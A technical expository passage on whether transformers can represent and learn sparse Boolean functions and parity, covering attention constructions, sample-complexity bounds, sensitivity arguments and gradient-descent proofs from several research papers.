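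These weights have to give the right answer on every string, including strings in which all the irrelevant bits are one. Random strings are easier because about half of their irrelevant bits are ones, so leakage mainly shifts the average by a constant. At c = 5, the averages for zero, one, two and three relevant ones cluster around 0.24, 0.41, 0.59 and 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If its feedforward ramps are in the right places, a network with smaller scores than the theorem uses would therefore almost never make a mistake on random test strings, but it could still fail on unusual ones.

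### When the count is not enough

Suppose the function should output 1 only when bit 2 is one and bits 5 and 7 are zero. A string whose only relevant one is at position 2 and a string whose only relevant one is at position 5 need different outputs, but the head above gives them nearly the same average because they have the same count. Passing the position vectors through the value matrix doesn't help, because the average of $e_{b_t} + p_t$ over the relevant positions is just the average of the bit vectors plus the average of the position vectors. The average of the position vectors is the same for every string, and nothing in the sum connects a bit to its position.

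The remedy with position vectors of this kind is to use s heads, one for each relevant position. The feedforward network then receives s separate numbers, each close to one bit, and can work as a lookup table. For three bits and the pattern (1, 0, 0), a hidden unit computes

$$\max(0,\ b_2 - b_5 - b_7),$$

which is 1 for that pattern and 0 for the other seven. One such unit for every pattern makes $2^s$ units, and the output weights hold the $2^s$ values of the function. Three bits take eight units, and twenty bits take more than a million. The small errors from leakage need ramps as before. Edelman and colleagues give a bound of $2^{O(s)}$ on the weight norms for a general function of s bits.

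Most Boolean functions of s bits require memory exponential in s, however the weights are arranged. There are $2^{2^s}$ Boolean functions of s bits, and a network that stores its weights in B bits has at most $2^B$ settings, so being able to compute all of them takes at least $2^s$ bits. Some functions, such as AND and parity, can need far less memory.

The need for several heads is less fundamental. One head can give the three relevant positions weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 by adding ln 2 and ln 4 to two of the scores. Its output is then close to

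$$\frac{b_2 + 2b_5 + 4b_7}{7},$$

which is different for each of the eight patterns. The scores need to grow only by up to (s − 1) ln 2, but the feedforward network now has to tell apart $2^s$ values on a single line, spaced about $1/2^s$ apart. It needs steep ramps in place of the extra heads, and any small error in the attention weights matters much more.

### Choosing the positions from the input

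The constructions so far fix the relevant positions in the weights, but a head can also choose them according to its input. In *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021) asked how many different attention patterns one head with fixed weights can produce when only its input changes. They had noticed that attention in DistilBERT, a small trained language model, usually concentrates on a few tokens, which change from sentence to sentence.

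They proved that a single pair of query and key matrices can approximate any sparse attention pattern, given a suitable input. A pattern is an L×L table of attention weights for a sequence of length L, with at most k non-zero entries in each row and each column. The non-zero entries within a row may differ by at most a factor of γ. For fixed k, γ and accuracy, the width of the queries and keys needs to grow only with the logarithm of L.

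The case k = 1, where every token attends to one other token, shows how the proof works. Each token has a random vector as its name, and these names are nearly perpendicular. The first half of a token's vector contains its own name, and the second half contains a large multiple of the name of the token it should attend to. The query matrix extracts the second half and the key matrix extracts the first, so the score is high where the names match and close to zero elsewhere. For a token to attend to several others, its second half contains a weighted sum of their names.

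For the general case, Likhosherstov and colleagues take logarithms of the desired weights, write the resulting table as a product of two L×L matrices, and compress both with the same random projection. A random projection maps long vectors to much shorter ones while roughly preserving their inner products. The width their proof requires is

$$d \ge \frac{32k^2}{\epsilon_2^2}\,\max\!\Big(\ln\frac{\gamma}{\epsilon_1} + \epsilon_2,\ 1\Big)^2\big(2\ln L + \ln(L-1) + \ln 2\big).$$

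Here $\epsilon_1$ limits the ratio of an unwanted weight to a wanted one in the same row, and $\epsilon_2$ limits the distortion of the ratios among the wanted weights. The same proof covers language models in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The constants are large. For k = 1, γ = 1, $\epsilon_1 = 0.15$, $\epsilon_2 = 1.41$ and a sequence of 512 tokens, the formula gives a width of about 3,400. A width of 1,024 would be enough to store the two matrices without compression, so the theorem is not useful at that length. In practice, Likhosherstov and colleagues produced patterns of the required accuracy at a width of 300 with the same settings. They also searched for the smallest sufficient width at lengths from 512 to 3,072, and a logarithmic curve fitted the results in all twelve settings they tried. These lengths span only a factor of six and k was never above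 2, so the simulations provide little evidence about much longer sequences or less sparse patterns.

Attention can also leak to unwanted tokens, as with Edelman and colleagues' head. The ratio of 0.15 limits each unwanted weight separately, so with 511 unwanted tokens, the chosen token could receive as little as 1.3% of the attention. To guarantee it a fixed share at every length, $\epsilon_1$ has to shrink like 1/L, and the required width then grows like $(\ln L)^3$, which is still far slower than L.

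The input contains all the information about the pattern, and the two matrices only extract it. In a working transformer, earlier layers would have to put the right names into the tokens. The theorem does not establish whether they can do this for a given task, or whether training would lead them to.

### How many examples identify the positions

A learner that does not know the relevant positions must infer them from labelled examples. For the parity of three unknown bits out of 400, there are 10,586,800 candidate sets of positions. Each label is 0 or 1, so m labels can distinguish at most $2^m$ candidates. Since $2^{23}$ is only 8,388,608, at least 24 labels are necessary. In general, for s unknown positions out of T, the number of labels needed is of order s log T.

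About the same number of examples is also enough. The general argument, from Edelman's *Studies in feature learning through the lens of sparse Boolean functions*, is that each random example halves the expected number of wrong candidates that still fit. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong set of three remains is below 1%.

AND takes more examples than parity. Only one random string in eight has the label 1, so most labels carry little information. The ANDs of two sets that share two positions also disagree on only an eighth of all strings, so the same calculation gives about 90 examples for 99% certainty. By this measure parity is easier to learn, because each example rules out more of the wrong candidates. The measure doesn't count computation, and a direct search would have to check millions of candidates.

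If g is unknown, the learner must also determine all $2^s$ of its values, which takes at least $2^s$ labels even when the positions are known. In the worst case, the number of examples must therefore grow exponentially with s, but only logarithmically with T.

### Why context length matters so little

A transformer has continuous weights, so it can represent infinitely many functions, and they can't simply be counted. Edelman and colleagues instead count the functions in a finite cover, a set chosen so that every function the network can compute is within ε of some member on all the training inputs. The size of the smallest cover is called the covering number, and its logarithm replaces the logarithm of the number of candidates in the argument for parity.

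For a transformer layer whose weight norms are at most C, their result is that, with 99% probability over the choice of m examples, every weight setting satisfies

$$\big|\text{training error} - \text{true error}\big| = \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{poly}(C)\,\log T}{m}}\right).$$

The tilde means that the formula omits further logarithmic factors, and poly(C) is some fixed power of C. The token dimension doesn't appear in the formula, although it did in Edelman and colleagues' first draft.

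The dependence on T is logarithmic partly because each score is a linear function of a token. With m examples of T tokens each, a cover has to approximate mT scores to within ε. A random projection to roughly $\log(mT)/\epsilon^2$ dimensions preserves all mT inner products closely enough, and a grid of points in that many dimensions is a cover. The logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to the number of dimensions, apart from a factor that depends on ε, so it grows with log T.

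The other fact is that small errors in the scores do not add up across tokens in the softmax. If every score changes by at most ε, each exponential and their sum change by a factor between $e^{-\epsilon}$ and $e^{\epsilon}$, so each attention weight changes by a factor between $e^{-2\epsilon}$ and $e^{2\epsilon}$. Since the weights sum to one, their absolute changes sum to at most $e^{2\epsilon} - 1$, or about 2ε for small ε, regardless of the number of tokens. In a plain sum over T tokens, errors of size ε could add up to Tε.

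If the norms stay fixed, increasing the input length from 400 to 160,000 tokens therefore only doubles the number of examples the bound requires. A sparse function requires slightly more, because its query weights must grow with log(Ts), which raises C.

Capacity must grow somewhat with T, even for heads that pick out a single position. For example, with 16 positions numbered from 0 to 15, we can choose four 16-bit strings whose bits at position t spell out t in binary. A head that attends only to position 13 outputs 1, 1, 0 and 1 on the four strings, because 13 is 1101 in binary. Each of the 16 possible labelings of the strings matches one position, so some head fits any given labels, and fitting these four examples is no evidence that the labels follow a rule. With T positions, the same is true of about $\log_2 T$ examples. Edelman and colleagues proved that the capacity of heads with unbounded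 weights grows at least as fast as $\log T$.

### The limit on the weights, and trainable positions

The bound on the weights also favours sparse functions, in the sense that it limits how many positions a head can select. The score of position t is $q \cdot p_t$, where the vector q combines the query and key weights. If the position vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the squares of all the scores add up to at most the squared length of q. A q of length 12.3 can therefore give a score of 7.09 to three positions out of 400, but not to four.

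The argument assumes that the position vectors are fixed. If they are trained too, training can turn any number of them towards q and the rest away from it, without making q longer. The head can then select any of the $2^{400}$ subsets of 400 positions. The logarithm of the number of subsets is proportional to the number of positions, T, so the number of examples needed could also grow in proportion to T. Edelman lists trainable position vectors, which the original vision transformer uses, among the cases the analysis cannot yet handle.

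The bound is also loose. Even with poly(C) and the hidden factors set to one, it would require about 600 examples for an error gap of 0.1 at T = 400, compared with 30 for identifying a parity by elimination. For networks with several layers, the bound has another factor that is exponential in the norms of the weight matrices.

Edelman and colleagues summarise the two results as showing that transformer layers of bounded norm can learn sparse functions from a number of examples that scales with log T. "Learn" here means that an ideal procedure searches all weight settings within the norm bound and returns one that fits the examples.

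Gradient descent differs from that procedure because it may stop at weights that don't fit the examples, or fit them with weights so large that the bound becomes useless, since ordinary training sets no limit on C. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their construction shows only that the solutions exist, and they ran training experiments on small synthetic tasks to see whether gradient descent finds them.

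## Why training can miss weights that exist

The standard example of a function that transformers can represent but usually fail to learn is the parity of a whole string. It is hard to learn because slightly wrong weights compute a very different function on long strings, and the usable weights fill very little of the weight space. All N bits count, so the learner does not have to search for the relevant positions. Parities of a few hidden bits are less sensitive to the exact weights, but the learner has to find those bits, and the computation needed rises steeply with their number.

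### Parity of a whole string

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer that computes parity at every length. As in the construction for sparse functions, the network produces its answer at an extra token. In the first layer, one head attends equally to all n tokens, which gives k/n, where k is the number of ones. Each token also encodes its own position i as i/n. A feedforward network compares the two numbers and sets a flag at the token whose position equals k. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another to even ones, and the network subtracts the second head's output from the first's. The result is positive if the flagged position k is odd and negative if it is even.

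The result is also tiny. For even n, its magnitude is at most 2/n², or two millionths for 1,000 tokens. Layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their spread, can bring it up to an ordinary size. Chiang and Cholak implemented the construction and measured perfect accuracy at lengths up to 1,000.

The construction depends on a weight that multiplies k/n and must equal 1. In a string with 500 ones, a value of 1.002 turns the count into 501, so the flag moves to an odd position and the answer is wrong. At 1.004 the answer is right again. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight near the correct value, the loss (the error that training reduces) oscillated rapidly, so gradient descent would have great difficulty settling there. They also trained transformers with the same layers, heads and positional encodings, starting from random weights, and none learned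 parity under any settings they tried.

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues trained five-layer transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of up to 500. On parity, ten runs averaged 56% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In a further 40 runs, they used validation strings of up to 80 bits to choose the model, and the best run reached 60%. Two kinds of recurrent network, which read a string one symbol at a time and keep a running memory, reached 100% in their best runs. The transformers did reach 100%, after rounding, on returning the first bit and on majority, which asks whether a string has more ones than zeros.

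Training can succeed on short strings. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trained transformers on parity, each at one fixed length between 4 and 30 bits, and collected 39 successful runs at length 25.

### Sensitivity

A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. Its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings. For 100-bit strings, the functions discussed so far compare as follows.

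| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity zero |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 100 | none |
| Parity of three bits | 3 | none |
| First bit | 1 | none |
| AND of three bits | 0.75 | 50% |
| Majority | about 8 | 84% |

Majority is highly sensitive only on inputs with almost equal numbers of ones and zeros, because flipping a single bit of any other input can't change which is more common.

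Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured the sensitivity of networks with random weights, meaning how often flipping a random input bit changes the output. If all Boolean functions were equally likely, a flip would change the output about half the time. In random transformers it did so far less often, and less often than in random LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. The researchers then trained both on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Random labels give no information about other strings, so the trained network's sensitivity reflects its own bias. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but transformers that fitted the labels ended with lower sensitivity than LSTMs that did.

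This preference helps when the target is simple but can hurt otherwise. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the preference makes transformers less able to learn Boolean functions when noise corrupts the input bits.

### Why sensitive functions need precise weights

The attention weights of a head sum to one, so over N tokens they average 1/N. A head can give a few bits a large influence on its output, but it cannot do this for all N bits at once. Parity requires every bit to have a large influence, so a later step has to magnify small differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer with average sensitivity $\mathrm{as}_N$ must satisfy

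$$C\cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{as}_N}{\sqrt{N\log N}} - \frac{H}{N}.$$

Here B is the product, over all layers, of the magnification by layer normalization, C grows with the size of the weights, and H is the number of heads. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly like $\sqrt{N}$, so longer strings need larger weights or stronger magnification. For majority and the first bit, the right-hand side stays bounded.

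Strong magnification also magnifies errors in the weights. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the network's output, equal to 1 or −1, and add a random change Δ of length ρ to the weights. For networks whose width D is more than 12 times their number of layers L, Hahn and Rofin proved that

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\ \liminf_{N\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\big(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-f_\theta(x)\big)^2 \;\ge\; \liminf_{N\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_N}{N} - L\,e^{-\Omega(D)}.$$

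The last term is negligible in wide networks. For parity, the right-hand side is then close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. However small the change in the weights, it typically makes the network inaccurate on long enough strings. For majority, $\mathrm{as}_N/N$ tends to zero, so the theorem does not imply this loss of accuracy.

Training stops near an exact solution without reaching it, and the remaining error matters more as the string grows. This is why success at one length does not carry over to longer strings.

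The experiments agree with the theory over the short range of input lengths they cover. In networks that had learned parity, the loss around the solution became steadily steeper as the length rose from 4 to 30. For majority and the first bit, it was orders of magnitude flatter and hardly changed with length. At length 25, the steepness jumped when the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, with labels from random functions. When the networks labeled the remaining strings, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the original ones.

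These failures occur when a transformer must answer in a single pass, and intermediate steps remove the obstacle. A network that writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, needs only the previous result and one new bit at each step. Hahn and Rofin found that the loss around such solutions stayed flat even at lengths of around 300. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to compute parity this way.

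Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the path training takes, so it does not prove that gradient descent must miss the solution. It also relies on average sensitivity, which is only 1 for a function that returns the first bit and 3 for a parity of three bits.

### How much of the weight space is left

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, instead count the strings at each level of sensitivity. They ask which functions a transformer can compute as the length N grows, when its weights are drawn at random from a fixed bounded region. They say a network computes a function if its output is at least a fixed margin above zero for one answer and at least that margin below zero for the other.

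The proof first bounds how much flipping one input bit can change the network's output. The output comes from a final token that carries no input bit, so flipping a bit can affect this token only through attention. If all attention scores lie between −A and A, each attention weight is at most $e^{2A}/N$. The flip therefore changes what the final token receives by at most a constant divided by N, and the change remains of order 1/N after further attention layers.

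Layer normalization can undo the shrinkage. A token with the entries 3.001 and 2.999 has a mean of 3 and a spread of 0.001, so normalization turns it into (1, −1). Swapping the two entries produces (−1, 1), and a difference of 0.002 has become a difference of 2. For a string x and the same string x′ with one bit flipped, Kövér and colleagues bound the change in the final token by

$$\frac{C}{N}\,\beta(x)\,\beta(x').$$

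For an input x, β(x) is the product, over all L layers, of one plus the layer's largest magnification at any token. The outputs for x and x′ can keep differing by a fixed amount as N grows only if β(x)β(x′) grows at least as fast as N. One of the two strings must then have a β of order at least $\sqrt N$, so some layer must magnify by at least about $N^{1/(2L)}$.

In practice, software adds a small positive number ε to the variance before dividing, which limits the magnification in each layer to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. With this limit, every transformer eventually fails on every function that depends on its input, including majority. But the limit is loose. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the value in Chiang and Cholak's training runs, β can reach about 100,000 in two layers and 10³⁰ in twelve. The main theorem therefore covers the case ε = 0, where there is no limit.

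Strong magnification then requires an unlikely coincidence. Just before normalization, the layer adds a vector of D biases to each token. To be magnified strongly, the sum must have nearly equal entries, so it has to lie close to the line on which all entries are the same. Hold all other weights fixed and draw each bias evenly between −ρ and ρ. The probability that the spread falls below η is at most

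$$\Big(\frac{\sqrt D\,\eta}{\rho}\Big)^{D-1}.$$

With three biases, the dangerous region is a thin tube through a cube, and halving the tube's radius divides its volume by about four. Halving η divides the bound by $2^{767}$ when there are 768 biases.

A magnification of $N^{1/(2L)}$ means a spread of $\eta = N^{-1/(2L)}$, so the bound for one token is a constant times $N^{-(D-1)/(2L)}$. The coincidence could happen at any of the N + 1 tokens, in the string itself or in any of its N neighbours, which multiplies the bound by about N². The probability that a given long string has non-zero sensitivity is therefore at most a constant times $N^{2-(D-1)/(2L)}$.

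To cover $N^{(D-1)/(2L)-5}$ strings at once, multiply by their number. The probability of failure then falls roughly like 1/N³. Since these probabilities have a finite sum over all lengths, only finitely many lengths fail, with probability one (this is the Borel–Cantelli lemma). The theorem follows:

> With probability one, a random transformer has at least $N^{(D-1)/(2L)-5}$ strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length N.

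A Boolean function chosen at random has on average exactly one string of sensitivity zero, and with probability about 0.37 it has none, so the result does not merely reflect what most Boolean functions are like.

Parity has no strings of sensitivity zero at any length, so all weight settings except a set of zero volume fail to compute it on long inputs. The same holds for the parity of any fixed number of bits and even for returning the first bit, because flipping any bit these functions depend on always changes the answer. The theorem does not rule out a positive volume of weights for majority or for the AND of three bits, which has sensitivity zero on half of all strings. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute majority fill a positive volume.

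The proof shows more than the theorem states, because its bound holds for any string chosen in advance. This contradicts the conjecture for networks wide enough for the theorem to be informative. For each even length N, we can choose a string with exactly N/2 ones. Majority has sensitivity N/2 at that string, since turning any zero into a one creates a majority. But with probability one, there is a length beyond which a random transformer has sensitivity zero at all the chosen strings. Beyond that length, it therefore computes majority incorrectly, or with too small a margin, on the chosen string or its neighbours.

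By the same bound, almost every transformer gives the same answer when one bit is flipped, on nearly all long strings. How many errors this forces depends on the function. For parity or the first bit, flipping the first bit always changes the correct answer, so the network can be right on only about half of all strings. For majority, it forces errors only on strings with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. At length 100, 16% of strings are one flip away from a different answer, and this share shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so on long strings a network can fail to compute majority exactly and still get nearly every random test string right.

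Kövér and colleagues drew 500 transformers with two to six layers for each of four ways of choosing random weights, and measured their sensitivity on 100-bit strings. The great majority of strings had sensitivity at or near zero. They then trained networks on 10,000 strings of the same length. All networks trained on the first bit or majority learned the function perfectly, with sensitivities near 1 for the first bit and near either 0 or 50 for majority. Networks trained on parity became more sensitive on some strings but never came close to a sensitivity of 100 on all of them. Parities of 5, 10, 20 or 50 bits gave similar results.

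### How far the theorem reaches

These experiments show a strong preference at length 100, but the theorem doesn't explain it at that length. With the width and depth of ViT-Base (D = 768, L = 12), the exponent is about 27. At N = 100 the theorem would then imply about 10⁵⁴ strings of sensitivity zero, but only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist. The implied number falls below the total number of strings only at roughly N = 208, so "sufficiently large" must mean at least that. Doubling the width raises this minimum to about 534.

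The proof applies only to far longer inputs. With biases between −1 and 1, its bound on the probability of a small spread is below one only if $N^{1/24}$ exceeds $\sqrt{768}$, which requires N above 10³⁴. The estimates assume the worst case throughout, so the effect may begin at much shorter lengths, but nobody has proved where. Kövér and colleagues point out that their results are asymptotic and that transformers do learn the first bit at practical lengths.

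At any single length, the volume is not zero. If a network computes parity of 30 bits with some margin, small changes to its weights leave all the answers correct. This is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's successful runs on short strings.

It is harder to show that a statement about random weights also applies to trained ones. Kövér and colleagues address this with a Bayesian argument. If someone repeatedly draws random weights and keeps only those that fit the training data, a set of weights with zero volume before this selection still has zero probability after it. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite experiments on other architectures in which gradient descent found particular functions about as often as this kind of selection would.

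That agreement is approximate, and it is weak evidence about functions that are extremely rare under random weights. Rarity alone also doesn't show that training will miss a function, since weights that classify photographs correctly are extremely rare among random ones and training finds them. Training can even approach a solution that has zero volume among the possible weights. When gradient descent fits a straight line to points that lie exactly on one, only one slope is correct, but training approaches it easily because a nearly correct slope gives nearly correct predictions. With parity, by Hahn and Rofin's theorem, nearly correct weights give useless answers on long strings. The case against learning parity at all lengths therefore rests on both results together, and it concerns where solutions lie without proving anything about gradient descent.

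The theorem is also compatible with the construction for sparse functions, where the attention scores grow with the logarithm of the length N. Kövér and colleagues instead fix the range of the weights before letting N grow, so the attention on any chosen positions becomes increasingly diluted.

Chiang and Cholak observed this dilution in training. Transformers that had learned to return the first bit from strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing at length 1,000. When all attention scores were multiplied by log n, where n is the number of tokens, the transformers generalized with perfect accuracy from every training length the researchers tried. The same change raised the BLEU score for English-to-Vietnamese translation from 11.4 to 12.4 in systems trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

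Larger attention scores help when a few positions matter, because a head can put most of its attention weight on those positions. In full parity all positions matter equally, so larger scores don't help. Hahn and Rofin's theorem still applies if the scores in the first layer grow with log N.

### The cost of searching

If the parity involves only a few hidden bits, average sensitivity is low, but training has to find the positions. The gradient contains very little information about them. Write the labels as 1 and −1, and let g be the derivative of the output $f_\theta$ with respect to one weight. For the squared error, the derivative with respect to that weight is

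$$2\,\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x)\,g(x)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)].$$

Only the second term contains the label y, so the gradient depends on the hidden positions only through the correlation between y and g.

The parities of two different sets of positions agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. If g² averages 1, the squares of g's correlations with all possible parities therefore add up to at most 1. There are about 10.6 million ways to choose three positions out of 400, so g's typical correlation with the parity of the right three is at most about 0.0003. An average over m random examples has an error of about $1/\sqrt m$, so detecting a correlation this small takes roughly ten million examples.

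The general result covers every method that learns only from averages over the data, known as statistical queries. If the method learns each average to within a tolerance τ, an answer that looks like chance can rule out at most 1/τ² candidate sets, so the number of averages must be at least about τ² times the number of sets. For s bits out of T and a fixed tolerance, this is of order $T^s$. Each training step computes one such average per weight, so a larger network can need fewer steps, but the total computation still grows with the number of candidate sets.

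This may explain part of what Kövér and colleagues observed. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five positions out of 100, and their networks had 10,000 examples, so failure on a five-bit parity is weak evidence about sensitivity. This argument doesn't apply to full parity, where the only possible set of positions is the whole string. With very few hidden bits, the search is feasible, and training on short strings often succeeds.

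The bound depends on no unproved assumption, but it applies only to methods that work from averages. Gaussian elimination uses individual examples instead. Each label without noise gives a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown positions, and elimination solves these equations for 400 positions in about 400³ = 64 million elementary operations, however many bits are in the parity. An exhaustive search for ten hidden bits would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ candidate sets to check.

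Gaussian elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because adding equations also accumulates their errors. Theorists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels when the number of hidden bits is large. Proving this would also prove that P differs from NP. The conjecture is much stronger than the bound for methods that use averages, which would still hold if someone found an efficient algorithm.

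### A failure in the output layer

For reasons unrelated to attention, training can also miss solutions that a model can represent. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, tested this with SpamLang, an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this rule for any number of symbols. The researchers trained models with 106 million weights, not counting those for the symbols, on 41 million tokens. The models learned the rule with 1,024 symbols. As the vocabulary grew towards 131,072 symbols, training became harder, until no learning rate in the tested range worked.

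Godey and Artzi attribute this to the output layer, which turns 576 numbers into one score for each symbol. During training, the error signal for all the scores passes back through the same layer into 576 numbers, and most of it is lost. In several families of trained language models, they found that the signal lost 95% to 99% of its size.

The SpamLang experiment alone doesn't isolate this cause, because enlarging the vocabulary also reduces how often each symbol occurs in training, from about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary to about 300 with the largest. In a second experiment, Godey and Artzi kept the vocabulary and data fixed and trained language models with two billion weights that differed only in how many dimensions the output layer could use. The model with 4,096 dimensions reached the final loss of the 32-dimension model with about one-sixteenth of the training data.

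## What gradient descent has been shown to learn

Edelman and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds sparse functions. They trained a one-layer transformer with 16 heads on m strings of T random bits, each labelled with the AND of the bits at the same three positions. They tried values of T from 100 to 800 and m from 50 to 200, and ran each combination 50 times with new strings, initial weights and positions for the three bits.

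Every run fitted its training strings perfectly, so the researchers used 10,000 new strings to test whether the network had found the right three bits. They counted a run as a success if its accuracy on the new strings rose above 99% at some point during training. A network that always answers 0 reaches 87.5%. In the two runs they show for T = 400, the network overfitted 100 examples but learned the function from 200. An exhaustive search needs about 90 examples, so gradient descent did not need many more.

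The number of examples needed for more than half of the runs to succeed grew more slowly than T. This is consistent with the log T in the theoretical bound, but also with other formulas, such as √T. The networks had trainable position vectors, and in that case the bound could grow in proportion to T, so training scaled better than the theory guarantees.

Edelman and colleagues trained networks on parities of three bits, using a fresh batch of 2,048 strings at each of 10,000 steps. With strings of 10, 15 or 20 bits, the loss stayed at the level of random guessing for a while, then dropped abruptly as the network reached perfect classification. Data were plentiful at these lengths, since each 10-bit string appears about twice per batch and each 20-bit string about 20 times per run. The result shows that gradient descent can find the three relevant bits, but not that it can do so from few examples.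 Above 50 bits, the researchers could not train a network to learn any parity.

These successes are compatible with the impossibility results for long inputs, since a network can still compute parity at any particular length. Short strings also leave few possibilities to search, with 1,140 ways to choose three positions out of 20 and 19,600 ways to choose them out of 50. By the earlier estimate, the gradient's typical correlation with the right parity is at most about 0.03 at 20 bits and 0.007 at 50 bits, while a correlation estimated from a batch of 2,048 strings has an error of about 0.02. Training combines many batches, so this comparison doesn't set a strict limit, but it is consistent with the failure at greater lengths.

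*Trapped by simplicity* found that transformers trained on noisy input bits still learned sparse parities and majorities of an odd number of bits, and did so better than LSTMs. It also reports failures on other functions.

### Two hidden bits in one step

Proofs can cover all input lengths, but existing ones apply to much simpler networks. The survey *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer trained on sequences generated from a hidden causal graph. The proof shows that gradient descent encodes the graph in the first attention layer, because attention shifts towards tokens that carry information about the next token.

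Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, studied the parity of two hidden bits. With bits written as 1 and −1, the label is $y = -x_i x_j$ for unknown positions i and j, and neither bit alone has any correlation with it. Their network has one layer and two heads, with attention weights $a_t$ and $\tilde a_t$, and computes

$$f(x) = -\Big(\sum_t a_t x_t\Big)\Big(\sum_t \tilde a_t x_t\Big).$$

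Each position has a fixed random unit vector in d dimensions. Training adjusts only one query vector per head, and the dot products of this vector with the position vectors are the head's attention scores. Because the output formula already multiplies the two heads' averages, the network only has to learn to attend to i with one head and j with the other.

On uniformly random strings, the mean squared error is

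$$\mathbb{E}(y-f)^2 = 1 - 2\,(a_i\tilde a_j + a_j\tilde a_i) + \mathbb{E}f^2.$$

Every attention weight starts close to 1/T, so raising the score of a relevant position reduces the error at a rate of order 1/T². For irrelevant positions, the effect is only about $\sqrt{\ln T/d}$ times as large. A learning rate of $d^{3/2}T^2$ cancels the factor 1/T², so a single step moves nearly all the attention of both heads to i and j.

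The heads must also attend to different bits. If both split their attention evenly between i and j, the output is 0 instead of 1 whenever the two bits differ, and the mean squared error is 0.5. Han and Ghoshdastidar therefore start the two query vectors as exact opposites. The head that starts slightly closer to i gets a slightly larger push towards i, the other gets a larger push towards j, and the high learning rate turns this small difference into an almost complete separation. They proved that if d ≥ (ln T)⁴, then with high probability the error on every string after one step is at most a constant times a negative power of T.

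The proof uses the exact gradient, averaged over all strings. With a finite sample, it requires about dT⁴ examples, which is almost seven trillion for T = 512 and d = 100. Han and Ghoshdastidar consider this bound loose. In their experiments, with 40,000 examples and lengths from 4 to 512, training succeeded reliably once d was large enough for the length.

The "polylogarithmic parameters" in the title are the 2d trained numbers, and they exclude the fixed position vectors, which contain dT numbers. Feedforward networks need a number of weights that grows at least linearly with T for the same task, but (ln T)⁴ is smaller than T only for strings longer than about 5,500 bits.

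Han and Ghoshdastidar also compared softmax attention with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, in 50 runs with T = 30. With the theorem's learning rate, about 80,000 here, softmax attention converged within a few passes through the data in almost all runs. Linear attention's error fluctuated around 0.5, and only about half of its runs converged. With a learning rate of 2, linear attention still failed in more than half of the runs. They conclude that softmax is necessary for such rapid learning, but this comparison is an experiment at one length, and they had derived the higher learning rate for softmax.

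The proof doesn't extend directly to three or more bits, because opposite starting points separate only two heads and the output formula multiplies only two averages.

### Learning through intermediate steps

A direct search soon becomes infeasible as the number of relevant bits grows, since there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose eight positions out of 400. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, avoid this search by having the network write down intermediate results. It computes the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then the parities of pairs of those results, until one bit remains. For eight relevant bits, this takes three rounds and produces seven results, each the parity of only two earlier bits.

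Lyu and colleagues' transformer has one layer and one head with purely positional attention. To produce a new bit, it takes the attention-weighted average z of earlier bits and outputs 1 with probability z², and −1 otherwise. If attention splits evenly between two bits, z² is 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ, which is their parity in this notation. They chose this activation for parity and use others for AND and OR. A fixed mask restricts each round to the results of the previous round. They call the masked network "pretrained", although no pretraining takes place.

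Attention starts out uniform over the n bits available in a round. If the correct result is the parity of bits a and b, the gradient of the expected reward is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n^2} - \frac{2}{n^3}\ \text{ for the scores of } a \text{ and } b, \qquad -\frac{2}{n^3}\ \text{ for all other scores.}$$

The training rule uses only the sign of each entry. One step with learning rate η therefore raises the two relevant scores by η and lowers the others by η, and each relevant bit then has the weight

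$$\frac{1}{2 + (n-2)\,e^{-2\eta}}.$$

For n = 400 and η = 5, the two relevant bits together receive 99% of the attention.

Lyu and colleagues apply this argument to two common ways of adapting a trained model. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own intermediate bits and receives a reward for each. They judge each bit by the bits the network computed it from, even if those were wrong, so every round receives useful feedback from the beginning and the network learns the whole chain in one step.

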